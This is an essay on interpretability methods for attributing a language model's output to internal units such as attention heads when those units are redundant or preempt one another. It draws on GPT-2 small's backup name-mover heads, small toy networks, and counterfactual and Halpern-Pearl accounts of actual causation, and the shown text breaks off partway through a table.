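# Attributing a neural network's output to internal units when pathways are redundant or preempt one another

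## Networks, interventions and two small examples of redundancy

Attribution means finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for a given output. Researchers usually remove or alter one part, run the network again and compare the two outputs. This works poorly when the network can produce the same output in more than one way, because removing one part may then change almost nothing, even if that part contributed a lot. Philosophers have studied the same problem in everyday causation, such as when two people throw rocks at the same bottle, and have developed several competing accounts of what makes something a cause.

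A much-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Three of the model's 144 attention heads help write that name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads made up for most of the loss. Removing those eight along with the first three did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

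### What the units write to

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. The residual stream is a running sum. It starts as a code for the token and its position, and each of the model's 12 layers adds to it:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (the outputs of the attention heads in layer i) + (the output of the MLP in layer i)

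An attention head gathers information from earlier positions in the text and adds it at the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a bank of neurons that works on one position at a time. This description comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (adityaiyer7, 2026) explains that each neuron, like each head, adds its own term to the sum. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum at the final position (layer normalisation) and converts it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

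The margin in the Mary and John example is a logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d makes the first name e^d times as probable as the second. At 2.57, "Mary" is about 13 times as probable as "John", and at 2.29, about 10 times. Researchers like this measure because it is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence in the text that a name should come next.

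### The forward pass as equations

A forward pass is one run of the network on an input. It computes every activation in a fixed order, each from the ones before it, so it has the form of what philosophers and statisticians call a causal model. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes such a model as a set of variables that characterise the world, with structural equations for how each variable's value depends on others. To intervene on a variable is to delete its equation, set the variable to a chosen value and recompute whatever depends on it. A causal model therefore predicts the effects of interventions as well as what one would observe without intervening, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains.

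A neural network's code and weights are the equations of its causal model, whereas a causal model of a disease is a hypothesis that may be wrong. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls networks complete causal graphs because they fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. Researchers can therefore compute the result of any intervention exactly, but they can agree on all these results and still disagree about which part of the network caused its output.

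A unit here is any internal part of the network that we can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a pattern of activation that an auxiliary network has identified.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a unit's activation to see what changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later units may rely on a head's average output as a sort of constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, so they instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. An ablated head would then still indicate that a name belongs there, but not which name. Another option is to use the activation from a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports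 the argument that this is better because both zeros and averages push the network too far from any state that a real input could produce. Mueller allows an exception for learned features, whose normal value is zero anyway.

The choice of replacement can matter a lot. Gong and colleagues ablated each head of GPT-2 small alone, ranked the heads by how much the output changed, and checked how well the ranking picked out the eight backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 when the replacements were zeros and 0.75 when they were averages.

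Activation patching runs the network on one input while giving a unit the activation it had on another. The two inputs are a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in some chosen respect. In noising, the researcher patches the corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether this disrupts the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher patches the clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether this restores it.

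*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that noising and denoising the same unit can give different results. In its made-up example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the second word is still random. Denoising the neuron restores it entirely, because its clean activation already reflects both words. So noising tests whether the behaviour needs the unit's clean activation, and denoising tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

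Patching can only reveal units that process the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt replaces "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", the experiment finds units that handle the landmark but misses those that represent the language as English. The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much in the Mary and John example. Changing the names but keeping their order and roles will locate units that represent which names occur, but not those that track position.

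Changing a unit can affect the output through the unit's own term in the final sum and through later units whose activations depend on it. The total effect is the change in the output when all downstream activations can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other units keep their original activations. Mueller calls the total effect an indirect effect, a term from mediation analysis, because the unit lies between input and output. Ordinary ablation and patching measure total effects.

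For direct effects Wang and colleagues devised path patching. To measure the direct effect of one head on the logits, they:

1. ran the model on an original and a new prompt and stored all activations;
2. ran the original prompt again, with the chosen head set to its activation from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original activation;
3. recorded how far the logit difference moved.

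They let the MLPs recompute in the second step, so they counted a route from the head through an MLP to the output as direct, which is a slightly looser definition than the one above.

### The name-mover heads and their backups

Wang and colleagues called the Mary and John task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with.

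Wang and colleagues used path patching, with three random names in the new prompt, to look for heads that directly affect the logits. Only a few had a strong effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head within the layer, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads put most of their attention on the indirect object, and further tests showed that they copy almost any name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name-mover heads. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These negative name-mover heads do the same thing with the opposite sign, lowering the logit of the correct name.

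The search then continued backwards to the heads that the name movers depend on. Some of these detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to steer the name movers' attention away from "John". The proposal includes 26 heads in all, in seven classes.

Many of these heads seemed to come in several copies. To check that they had not missed any, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference dropped by only 5%. (Gong and colleagues' figures amount to a drop of 11%, but they used different prompts and replaced activations with zeros by default.) When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated, heads that had previously had a slight positive effect were the main contributors. The negative heads had also changed: they now reduced the logit difference less, and head 10.7 increased it.

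Wang and colleagues picked eight of the heads that helped after the ablation and named them backup name-mover heads. They set the threshold at an effect of 2%, which they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the original name movers. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to "John".

The backups also contribute to the output in the undamaged model. Gong and colleagues, who developed conditional co-ablation to find such heads, measured the eight backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference at +0.57 before removing the name movers and +1.68 after. Interpretability researchers use the term self-repair when an output partly survives the removal of a unit because the contributions of other units change. They disagree about why those contributions change.

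### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. Researchers run a circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it. F(C) is the average logit difference of circuit C run this way, and F(M) is that of the full model.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The 26-head circuit has a gap of 0.46, so it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its gap was only 0.1, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to include the backups.

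Completeness is the stricter requirement that a circuit include every part that can carry the behaviour. To test it, we remove the same set of units K from the circuit C and the full model M, then compare their scores F on the task. The gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K within the circuit. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and combines their results with OR. Either sub-circuit alone is faithful. But suppose the proposed circuit contains only the first, and K is all of it. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model can still perform the task with the second sub-circuit, so the gap is large.

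Testing every K is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When K was chosen at random or as a whole class of heads, the 26-head circuit looked complete, but the simpler one did not. A search that built K one unit at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the original logit difference, and gaps about as large for the simpler circuit. The 26-head circuit, the best known in the field, is therefore faithful but incomplete.

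A third criterion, minimality, is meant to keep unnecessary units out of the circuit. Each unit in the circuit must matter once some set of other units is removed. Every unit in the 26-head circuit passed, although some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

### This output, or outputs of this kind

Most of the numbers so far are averages over many sentences. They bear on what usually causes GPT-2 small to produce the right name, not on what caused it to produce "Mary" after one particular sentence. Philosophers make the same distinction between type causation ("smoking causes cancer") and token causation, which relates particular events. *The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that token causation is also called actual causation. An actual cause is therefore whatever caused one particular outcome.

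Redundancy makes it easy to confuse a head's average contribution with its contribution on a particular sentence. Suppose each of two heads writes the name on half of all sentences while the other does nothing. Averaged over all sentences, each head appears to contribute half the effect, although only one head writes the name on any given sentence.

### Suzy's and Billy's rocks

Philosophers have mostly discussed redundancy on single occasions. In their favourite example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and it breaks. Both aim perfectly, and either rock alone would have broken it.

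In one version of the story, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. This is symmetric overdetermination, in which two or more causes are active together and each would have been enough alone. In the other version, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle first, and Billy's flies through the space where it stood. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise. According to Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003), the candidate causes have equal causal status in overdetermination, whereas only one of them is actually a cause in preemption.

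People's judgements are much firmer about preemption than about rocks that hit simultaneously. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle if her rock hit it first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis thought that we have no clear judgement about simultaneous hits, so such cases were unsuitable for testing a theory of causation. Schaffer disagrees and argues that each throw is a cause in its own right.

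The same encyclopedia entry divides preemption into early and late. Suzy and Billy are a case of late preemption, because Billy's process is cut short only when Suzy's finishes, with her rock hitting the bottle. In early preemption, the backup process stops before the first one finishes. For example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second does not fire after seeing the first pull her trigger.

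How one writes the equations matters here. A model with only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) contains the single equation

shatters = Suzy throws OR Billy throws

and *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that this does not distinguish simultaneous hits from Suzy's rock hitting first. The remedy is to add variables for the two hits. In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Billy's rock hits the intact bottle just in case he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. A neural network arrives with its equations already written, but a researcher still has to decide whether to treat heads, neurons or learned features as the variables, and too coarse a choice can hide an asymmetry in the same way.

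### The two-copy network and the backup network

Two very small networks reproduce these patterns in isolation. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and X is the input.

The two-copy network has two units that do the same thing:

- A = X
- B = X
- Y = A OR B

This is symmetric overdetermination. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, use the same equation for their standard case, in which a neuron fires if either of two others does.

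The backup network has a main route through A and D, and a backup B that comes on only if A fails:

- A = X
- D = A
- B = X AND NOT A
- Y = D OR B

It has the same structure as the assassins' story. X stands for the dictator appearing, A for the first assassin pulling the trigger, D for her bullet in flight, B for the second assassin shooting, and Y for the dictator's death.

In a variant, the backup takes D as an input instead of A, so that B = X AND NOT D. If D is the impact of Suzy's rock and B the impact of Billy's, the network has the same equations as the late-preemption version of the rock example.

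| Network | X | A | D | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-copy | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Two-copy | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Backup (B reads A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup (B reads A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variant (B reads D) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Variant (B reads D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simple artificial neurons can compute all of this. Each unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 0.5. Y gives both of its inputs weight 1, and the backup B gives X weight 1 and A (or D, in the variant) weight −1.

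The output to explain is Y = 1 on the clean input X = 1. The corrupted input is X = 0, which turns every unit off, so noising a unit in these networks has the same effect as ablating it to zero. GPT-2 small partly fits both patterns, because its backups contribute a little even when the name movers are intact. When the name movers are ablated, the backups make up for only part of the loss.

The backup network and its variant have identical rows in the table, so they behave the same on ordinary inputs and differ only under intervention. If we set D to 0 while X = 1, B stays off in the backup network because A is still on, but B switches on in the variant.

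## The view that a cause is a unit whose removal changes the output

Ablation rests on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. David Hume stated this idea in 1748, and Lewis (1973) turned it into a theory in *Causation*. When two events c and e have both occurred, e depends causally on c if e would not have occurred without c. Lewis counts every such dependence as causation.

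To determine what would have happened without c, Lewis considers the possible world most similar to ours in which c does not occur. In that world, history matches ours until shortly before c, when a small violation of the laws of nature prevents c. Everything afterwards follows the laws again. The causes of c therefore stay as they were. If a barometer had given a higher reading, for example, the air pressure would have been the same and the reading would have been wrong.

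Ablation follows the same recipe. The units before the ablated one keep their activations, the researcher overwrites one unit in violation of the network's equations, and all later units respond as usual. Noising does this with an activation from a corrupted prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of noising a unit n as

I(n) = L(clean run with n set to its corrupted activation) − L(clean run)

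where L is any measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. This is a total effect. If causation were simply dependence, n would be a cause whenever I(n) differs from zero.

Lewis defines causation through chains of dependence, because he thinks causation is transitive (if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e) and dependence sometimes is not. A causal chain is a sequence of actual events in which each depends on the one before, and one event causes another if a chain leads from the first to the second. An event can therefore be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it.

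### Verdicts on the two networks

The table gives the result of setting each unit to 0 while X = 1. The output to explain is Y = 1.

| Network | Unit set to 0 | Response of the others | Y | Does Y depend on the unit? | Does a chain lead to Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-copy | A | B stays on | 1 | No | No |
| Two-copy | B | A stays on | 1 | No | No |
| Backup (B reads A) | A | D goes off, B comes on | 1 | No | Yes, through D |
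| Backup (B reads A) | D | A stays on, B stays off | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Variant (B reads D) | A | D goes off, B comes on | 1 | No | No |
| Variant (B reads D) | D | A stays on, B comes on | 1 | No | No |

Under this theory, the input X is the only cause of the output in the two-copy network. Neither A nor B is a cause, and chains of dependence do not change this, because no unit lies between either copy and the output. Lewis did not see this as a problem, because he did not count such cases as tests of a theory.

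Chains of dependence were meant for cases like the backup network. Removing A does not change Y, but D depends on A, and Y depends on D. Lewis anticipates the objection that the backup would have taken over without D, and answers that the first cause would still have been there to hold it back. In the network, A is still on when we remove D, so B stays off and Y goes off. Finding this chain requires ablating D while recording Y, and separately ablating A while recording D. An experimenter who ablates A and records only Y will miss it.

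When the backup reads D instead, the chain breaks because Y no longer depends on D. Collins describes the same failure in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, where the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight because Billy's rock is on its way throughout. Yet it is odd that A is a cause in only one of the two networks, since they run identically on the clean input: A activates D, D activates Y, and B does nothing.

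The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small are more like D in the variant. They write directly to the output, so no chain can run through a later unit. Their backup heads contribute more when the name-movers are removed.

### What chains cost

The best-known objection to chains is an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, so a chain leads from the boulder to the survival. But few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have been fine without it.

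As equations, with 1 for "yes", the story is:

- Duck = Boulder
- Clear path = NOT Boulder
- Survival = Duck OR Clear path

The backup network has the same equations as the boulder case once we fix X at 1. D = A corresponds to the ducking, B = NOT A to the clear path, and Y = D OR B to survival. The chain from A to Y therefore matches the chain from the boulder to survival, so a theory that uses only the equations and the actual values must count both A and the boulder as causes, or neither. Counting A but not the boulder requires a further assumption, such as which states are normal.

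Lewis accepts both that causation is transitive and that the boulder caused the hiker's survival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that such examples confuse whether boulders generally help hikers survive with whether this one did. Boulders generally do not, but this one caused the ducking that saved the hiker. Other philosophers conclude that causation is not transitive.

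Another counterexample in the same encyclopedia entry, from Douglas Ehring, is closer to how transformers work. Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but the salts did not cause the ignition. L. A. Paul argues that the salts affected the flame's colour, whereas the flame's contact with the material caused the ignition. Similarly, an attention head's activation is a long list of numbers, and an earlier unit may change some of them while the output depends on others. A circuit diagram with one arrow from the earlier unit to the head and another from the head to the output would then show a chain, even though the earlier unit has no effect on the output.

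Mueller argues that dependence in neural networks will usually fail to be transitive. Following Halpern, Mueller notes that transitivity is guaranteed if the first unit can be set to produce any value of the middle unit, and the middle unit lies on every path from the first unit to the last. Neither condition is likely to hold for a single neuron or head, because many units feed into it and many paths go around it. In the backup network, for instance, A also reaches Y through B. The whole residual stream between two layers lies on every path, but it is too coarse a unit to interpret easily. Mueller advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two units it connects.

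If a circuit includes only units that affect the final output, it leaves out the steps by which the network builds intermediate results. Mueller shows this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists ("1, 2, 3" and then "4"). The circuit of learned features that Marks and colleagues published for this behaviour includes a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit leads into that feature, so the circuit does not explain where it comes from.

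Mueller reran their method with one change, measuring effects on the layer-3 feature instead of on the output. In the new circuit, features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect runs of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing runs. A parallel series of features starts with commas and narrows to commas in lists of numbers. The circuit also contains features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts Mueller happened to use. A circuit that included every local dependence would be too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them and using more varied texts to exclude the incidental ones.

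### Influence

Lewis later revised the theory in *Causation As Influence* (2000), partly because of a kind of preemption in which nothing interrupts the backup. For example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the higher rank, so the major's order is the cause, but the sergeant's order reaches them too. The advance does not depend on any intermediate event.

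On the new theory, we ask what would have happened if the cause had been slightly different, as well as what would have happened without it. One event influences another if a range of small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred. One event causes another if a chain of such influence connects them. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier or harder, the bottle would have shattered a little earlier or differently, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Likewise, if the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated.

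Influence cannot help with the networks as they stand, because each unit can be on in only one way. Collins reports a similar counterexample, in which a wizard can cast only one spell at only one time. Influence can help when activations are graded. In a graded version of the variant, D copies the value of A, B switches on fully if D falls below 0.5, and Y is the sum of D and B. Lowering A from 1 to 0.9 lowers Y from 1 to 0.9, so A influences Y. Removing A altogether turns B on and leaves Y at 1, so ablation misses a cause that the small change reveals.

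The drawback is that influence is common. Lewis had earlier discussed a victim who eats pudding and then takes poison, which kills more slowly on a full stomach. The pudding influences how the victim dies, but Collins and others deny that it is a cause of death. Almost every unit in a language model shifts the logits slightly, so a researcher who uses influence needs a threshold for how much makes a unit a cause.

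### Mueller's argument about redundancy

Mueller's other main claim is that ablating one unit at a time systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons both raise the activation of a third, and either alone raises it nearly to its ceiling. Ablating one makes little difference, so a search over single neurons would miss both. Two neurons can look like duplicates on a narrow set of questions even if they respond to different things. For example, one might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, with both feeding a unit that predicts country names.

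Mueller's evidence that redundancy is widespread is that researchers can prune models or distil them into smaller ones with little loss in performance. This evidence is indirect, because a model can contain many dispensable units without having two that would each have been enough for the same output. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several units promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

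For preemption, Mueller cites the backup heads in GPT-2 small and argues that ablation would find the preempting unit but miss the backup until the preempting unit had been ablated. This is too optimistic. In the backup network, A preempts B, but ablating A has no effect because B fully replaces its contribution. Ablation can find a preempting unit only if the replacement is partial, as in GPT-2 small, where the backups make up for most but not all of the loss. Ablation does find D in the backup network, but only because removing D does not switch on the backup.

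It is also unclear whether missing the backup is a mistake. In the clean run B is off, so it did not cause the output, just as the assassin who never fired did not kill the dictator. Missing B matters if we want to know which units could carry the behaviour, as we do when testing for completeness, but not if we want to know what caused this output.

The backups in GPT-2 small fall between these cases because they contribute something even when the name movers are intact. Collins describes a similar example by Hall and Paul, in which Suzy and Billy push a heavy box together. Suzy pushes as hard as she can, and Billy, who could move the box alone, sees this and pushes less hard than he might. Both seem to be causes of the box moving, yet it would have moved without Suzy, because Billy would have pushed harder. Similarly, the backups contribute more when the name movers are removed.

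Despite these problems, Mueller defends methods based on removal. Theories that define causes by regular succession cannot easily separate causation from correlation. Theories that define causes by the transfer of a conserved quantity must specify what that quantity would be in a transformer. Many alternatives also arose because scientists often cannot observe what would have happened otherwise, as in a clinical trial. With a neural network they can, by setting any activation and rerunning the network. A change in the output is good evidence of dependence, though the lack of a change is poor evidence against causation.

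Mueller proposes better experiments rather than a different theory. The recommendations are to ablate combinations of units, using a greedy search because testing all combinations is impossible, to vary the prompts and measures, and to activate units that are off, as in denoising. Researchers could also build small networks with known overdetermination and preemption and check which methods find the redundant units.

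Mueller argues that overlooking a few causes can matter even when there are many to search, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the omissions would then be biased towards those kinds. Similar puzzles arise when effects come in degrees, as they do in networks, rather than being all-or-nothing. One unit can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first unit has little effect on the output. Researchers also usually apply a cutoff to decide which units belong in a circuit, which turns graded effects back into a yes-or-no classification.

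### Gradient approximations

Even single ablations are expensive in a large model, since each takes a forward pass. Kramár and colleagues calculate that for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B (a Google DeepMind language model) has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, counting each neuron separately at each position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store every activation.
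2. Run a backward pass from the clean output. This computes the gradient for every activation, meaning how fast L changes as that activation changes.
3. For each unit, multiply the change in activation by the gradient.

The estimate for unit n is

Î(n) = (n(corrupted) − n(clean)) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken at the clean activation.

This assumes that L keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the corrupted activation. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

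That assumption fails when a unit feeds into something saturated, meaning that its output has levelled off. Consider a smooth version of OR:

Y = σ(10(A + B − 0.5))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With A and B both at 1, Y is almost exactly 1 and the curve is almost flat there, so the gradient for A is about 0.000003. Attribution patching would therefore predict that removing A lowers Y by 0.000003. Removing A actually lowers Y by 0.007, and removing both units lowers it by 0.993.

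The gradient underestimates the effect of removing A, and the effect of removing A understates the combined effect of A and B. These errors are separate, since the first can occur without any redundancy. If B is absent and A alone turns Y on, the estimated drop is 0.07 and the true drop is 0.99.

Integrated gradients reduce the first error by averaging the gradient over many points between the corrupted and clean activations. If we vary A from 0 to 1 and leave B at 1, the result equals the effect of removing A, which is 0.007. If we vary A and B together, each gets half of the joint effect, or about 0.497. The method can therefore give credit to redundant units, but only if the researcher varies them together.

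Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, a version of attribution patching that corrects two sources of error. One is saturation in attention. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions and converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When one position has nearly all the weight, a small change to the query barely changes the weights, but replacing the query may shift attention to another position. AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

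The other source of error is cancellation between a unit's direct effect and its effects through later units, which can have opposite signs. Suppose removing a head directly lowers the logit difference by 1.0, and a later layer compensates by adding 0.9. The total effect is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, which is ten times too small.

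AtP* handles this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculating the estimate each time and averaging the sizes of the results. With L layers, the score is

(1 / (L − 1)) × (the sum of the L estimates, ignoring their signs)

In the 12-layer example, blocking the compensating layer gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The 12 estimates sum to 1.1, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.1, so the head is no longer overlooked. Of the three most badly underestimated neurons that this step recovered in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation.

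These repairs make attribution patching estimate the results of single-unit patching more accurately. They do not help when single-unit patching itself gives the wrong answer, as with two saturated copies. Kramár and colleagues note that their benchmark gives less weight to a unit when later ones compensate for its removal, which may hide further misses.

Their recommended workflow can even discard a correct result. They use the estimates to pick promising units, then patch each one to rule out false positives. In the graded variant above, the gradient for A is 1, so attribution patching predicts that removing A will lower Y from 1 to 0. When the researcher then patches A, the backup comes on and Y doesn't change, so the researcher drops A from the list.

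Kramár and colleagues also test random sets of units to check for effects they have missed. For each unit, they compare the average effect of sets that include it with the average effect of sets that do not. If units interact, the result differs from the single-unit effect, and they treat this difference as bias. With redundant units, however, the difference is informative. If each set includes each unit of the two-copy network with probability p, removing A changes the output only when B is also in the set, so A's average effect is −p, whereas patching A alone gives an effect of zero.

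### How much single removals miss

Two studies from 2026 compare the effects of removing units one at a time and together. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to sort or reverse lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked each model's 16 attention heads and four MLPs by gradient and by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated, and called components that ranked much higher by gradient "Gradient Bloats".

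In the ten sorting models, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them from a model lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from the individual results, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss for one component, not by the sum of the losses. Calculated this way, four components that did not interact would have a ratio of 4. Ye's counts give an average of 3.5 such heads per model, so, leaving aside any MLPs, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is roughly four times that.

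The models also differed a great deal. In one, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and removing the whole group lowered it by 14, which does not suggest redundancy. In another, single removals slightly improved accuracy, but joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero. An experimenter ablating one component at a time in that model would have found no important components in the group.

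Ye's results are not evidence of how well attribution patching works, because the two methods use different gradients. Ye measured how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in a component's weights. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient with respect to an activation by the change in that activation between two prompts. Redundant components could therefore have high gradients in Ye's models, even though the copies in a saturated OR have gradients near zero.

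In the other study, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed pretrained vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. They identified a small group of heads that help the model answer from general knowledge ("red") instead of from the picture ("blue"). They then set these heads to zero, one at a time and as a group, in cases that the intact model got right.

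| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by removing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by removing the most effective single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could produce | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the group flipped 145 of 212 answers, and for 124 of those, removing any one head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B, this was true of only 41 of 116 flipped answers, largely because a single head accounted for so much of the group's effect. How much single-head ablation misses therefore varies widely between models, even on the same task.

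Whether removing a unit changes the output also depends on what the researcher measures. Lietzow and colleagues found that removing a single head reduced the margin in favour of the right answer by 0.2 to 1.7, even where the answer did not flip. Suppose that five heads each add 1 to a margin of 5. Removing any one leaves a margin of 4 and the same answer, so a test that counts flipped answers finds no causes, while a test that measures the margin finds all five. The heads' effects add up, as Mueller expected, and no head has to compensate for the loss of another. Ye's measure, the share of lists sorted without any mistake, has a similar threshold, so some of the excess damage there may arise in the same way.

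GPT-2 small has a different kind of redundancy. Gong and colleagues measured the logit difference itself, which has no threshold, and removing the name movers and their backups together still reduced it by more than the sum of the separate effects.

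## The view that a cause makes a difference once other units are held fixed

When removing a unit doesn't change the output, it is often because other units responded to the removal. One remedy is to hold some of the other units at their activations from the original run so that they can't respond, then remove the unit again and check whether the output changes.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives the best-known definition of this kind. They published a first version in 2001 and a corrected one in 2005. Both versions allow hypothetical settings of the other variables, as long as these don't interfere with the process that actually occurred. In 2015 Halpern replaced these restrictions with a simpler one, under which other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values.

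### The definition

Let M be the network, u its input, and φ the output to explain. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true when the network runs on u, and [C ← c′]φ means that φ would be true if we set the units C to c′. According to the 2015 version, a set of units C with activations c is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ C = c and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The units really had these activations, and the output really occurred.
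- AC2: there is a set W of other units, with actual activations w, and a different setting c′ of C, such that (M, u) ⊨ [C ← c′, W ← w]¬φ. Changing C while W stays as it was changes the output.
- AC3: no smaller part of C satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

W can be empty, so any unit whose removal alone changes the output is a cause. When C contains several units, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

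The 2005 version has the same AC1 and AC3, but its AC2 has two parts. Z stands for all the units outside W, and z for their actual activations.

- (a) (M, u) ⊨ [C ← c′, W ← w\*]¬φ, where w\* can be any setting of W, including one that did not occur.
- (b) (M, u) ⊨ [C ← c, W′ ← w\*, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z. If C keeps its actual activations, the output must survive all these partial changes.

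Half (b) is needed because half (a) alone is too permissive. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw would count as a cause under half (a) alone. Half (b) requires the bottle to break when Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and Billy's rock misses as it actually did. The bottle does not break in that case, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

The 2001 version did not consider subsets of W, and a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl led to their inclusion. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2015 version avoids this result without a half (b), because under that version we can never suppose that the second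 man fired.

### Verdicts on the two networks

In the backup network with X = 1, A and D are on and B is off. The table shows what happens when we set A to 0 and freeze different units at their actual values.

| Units frozen | D | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
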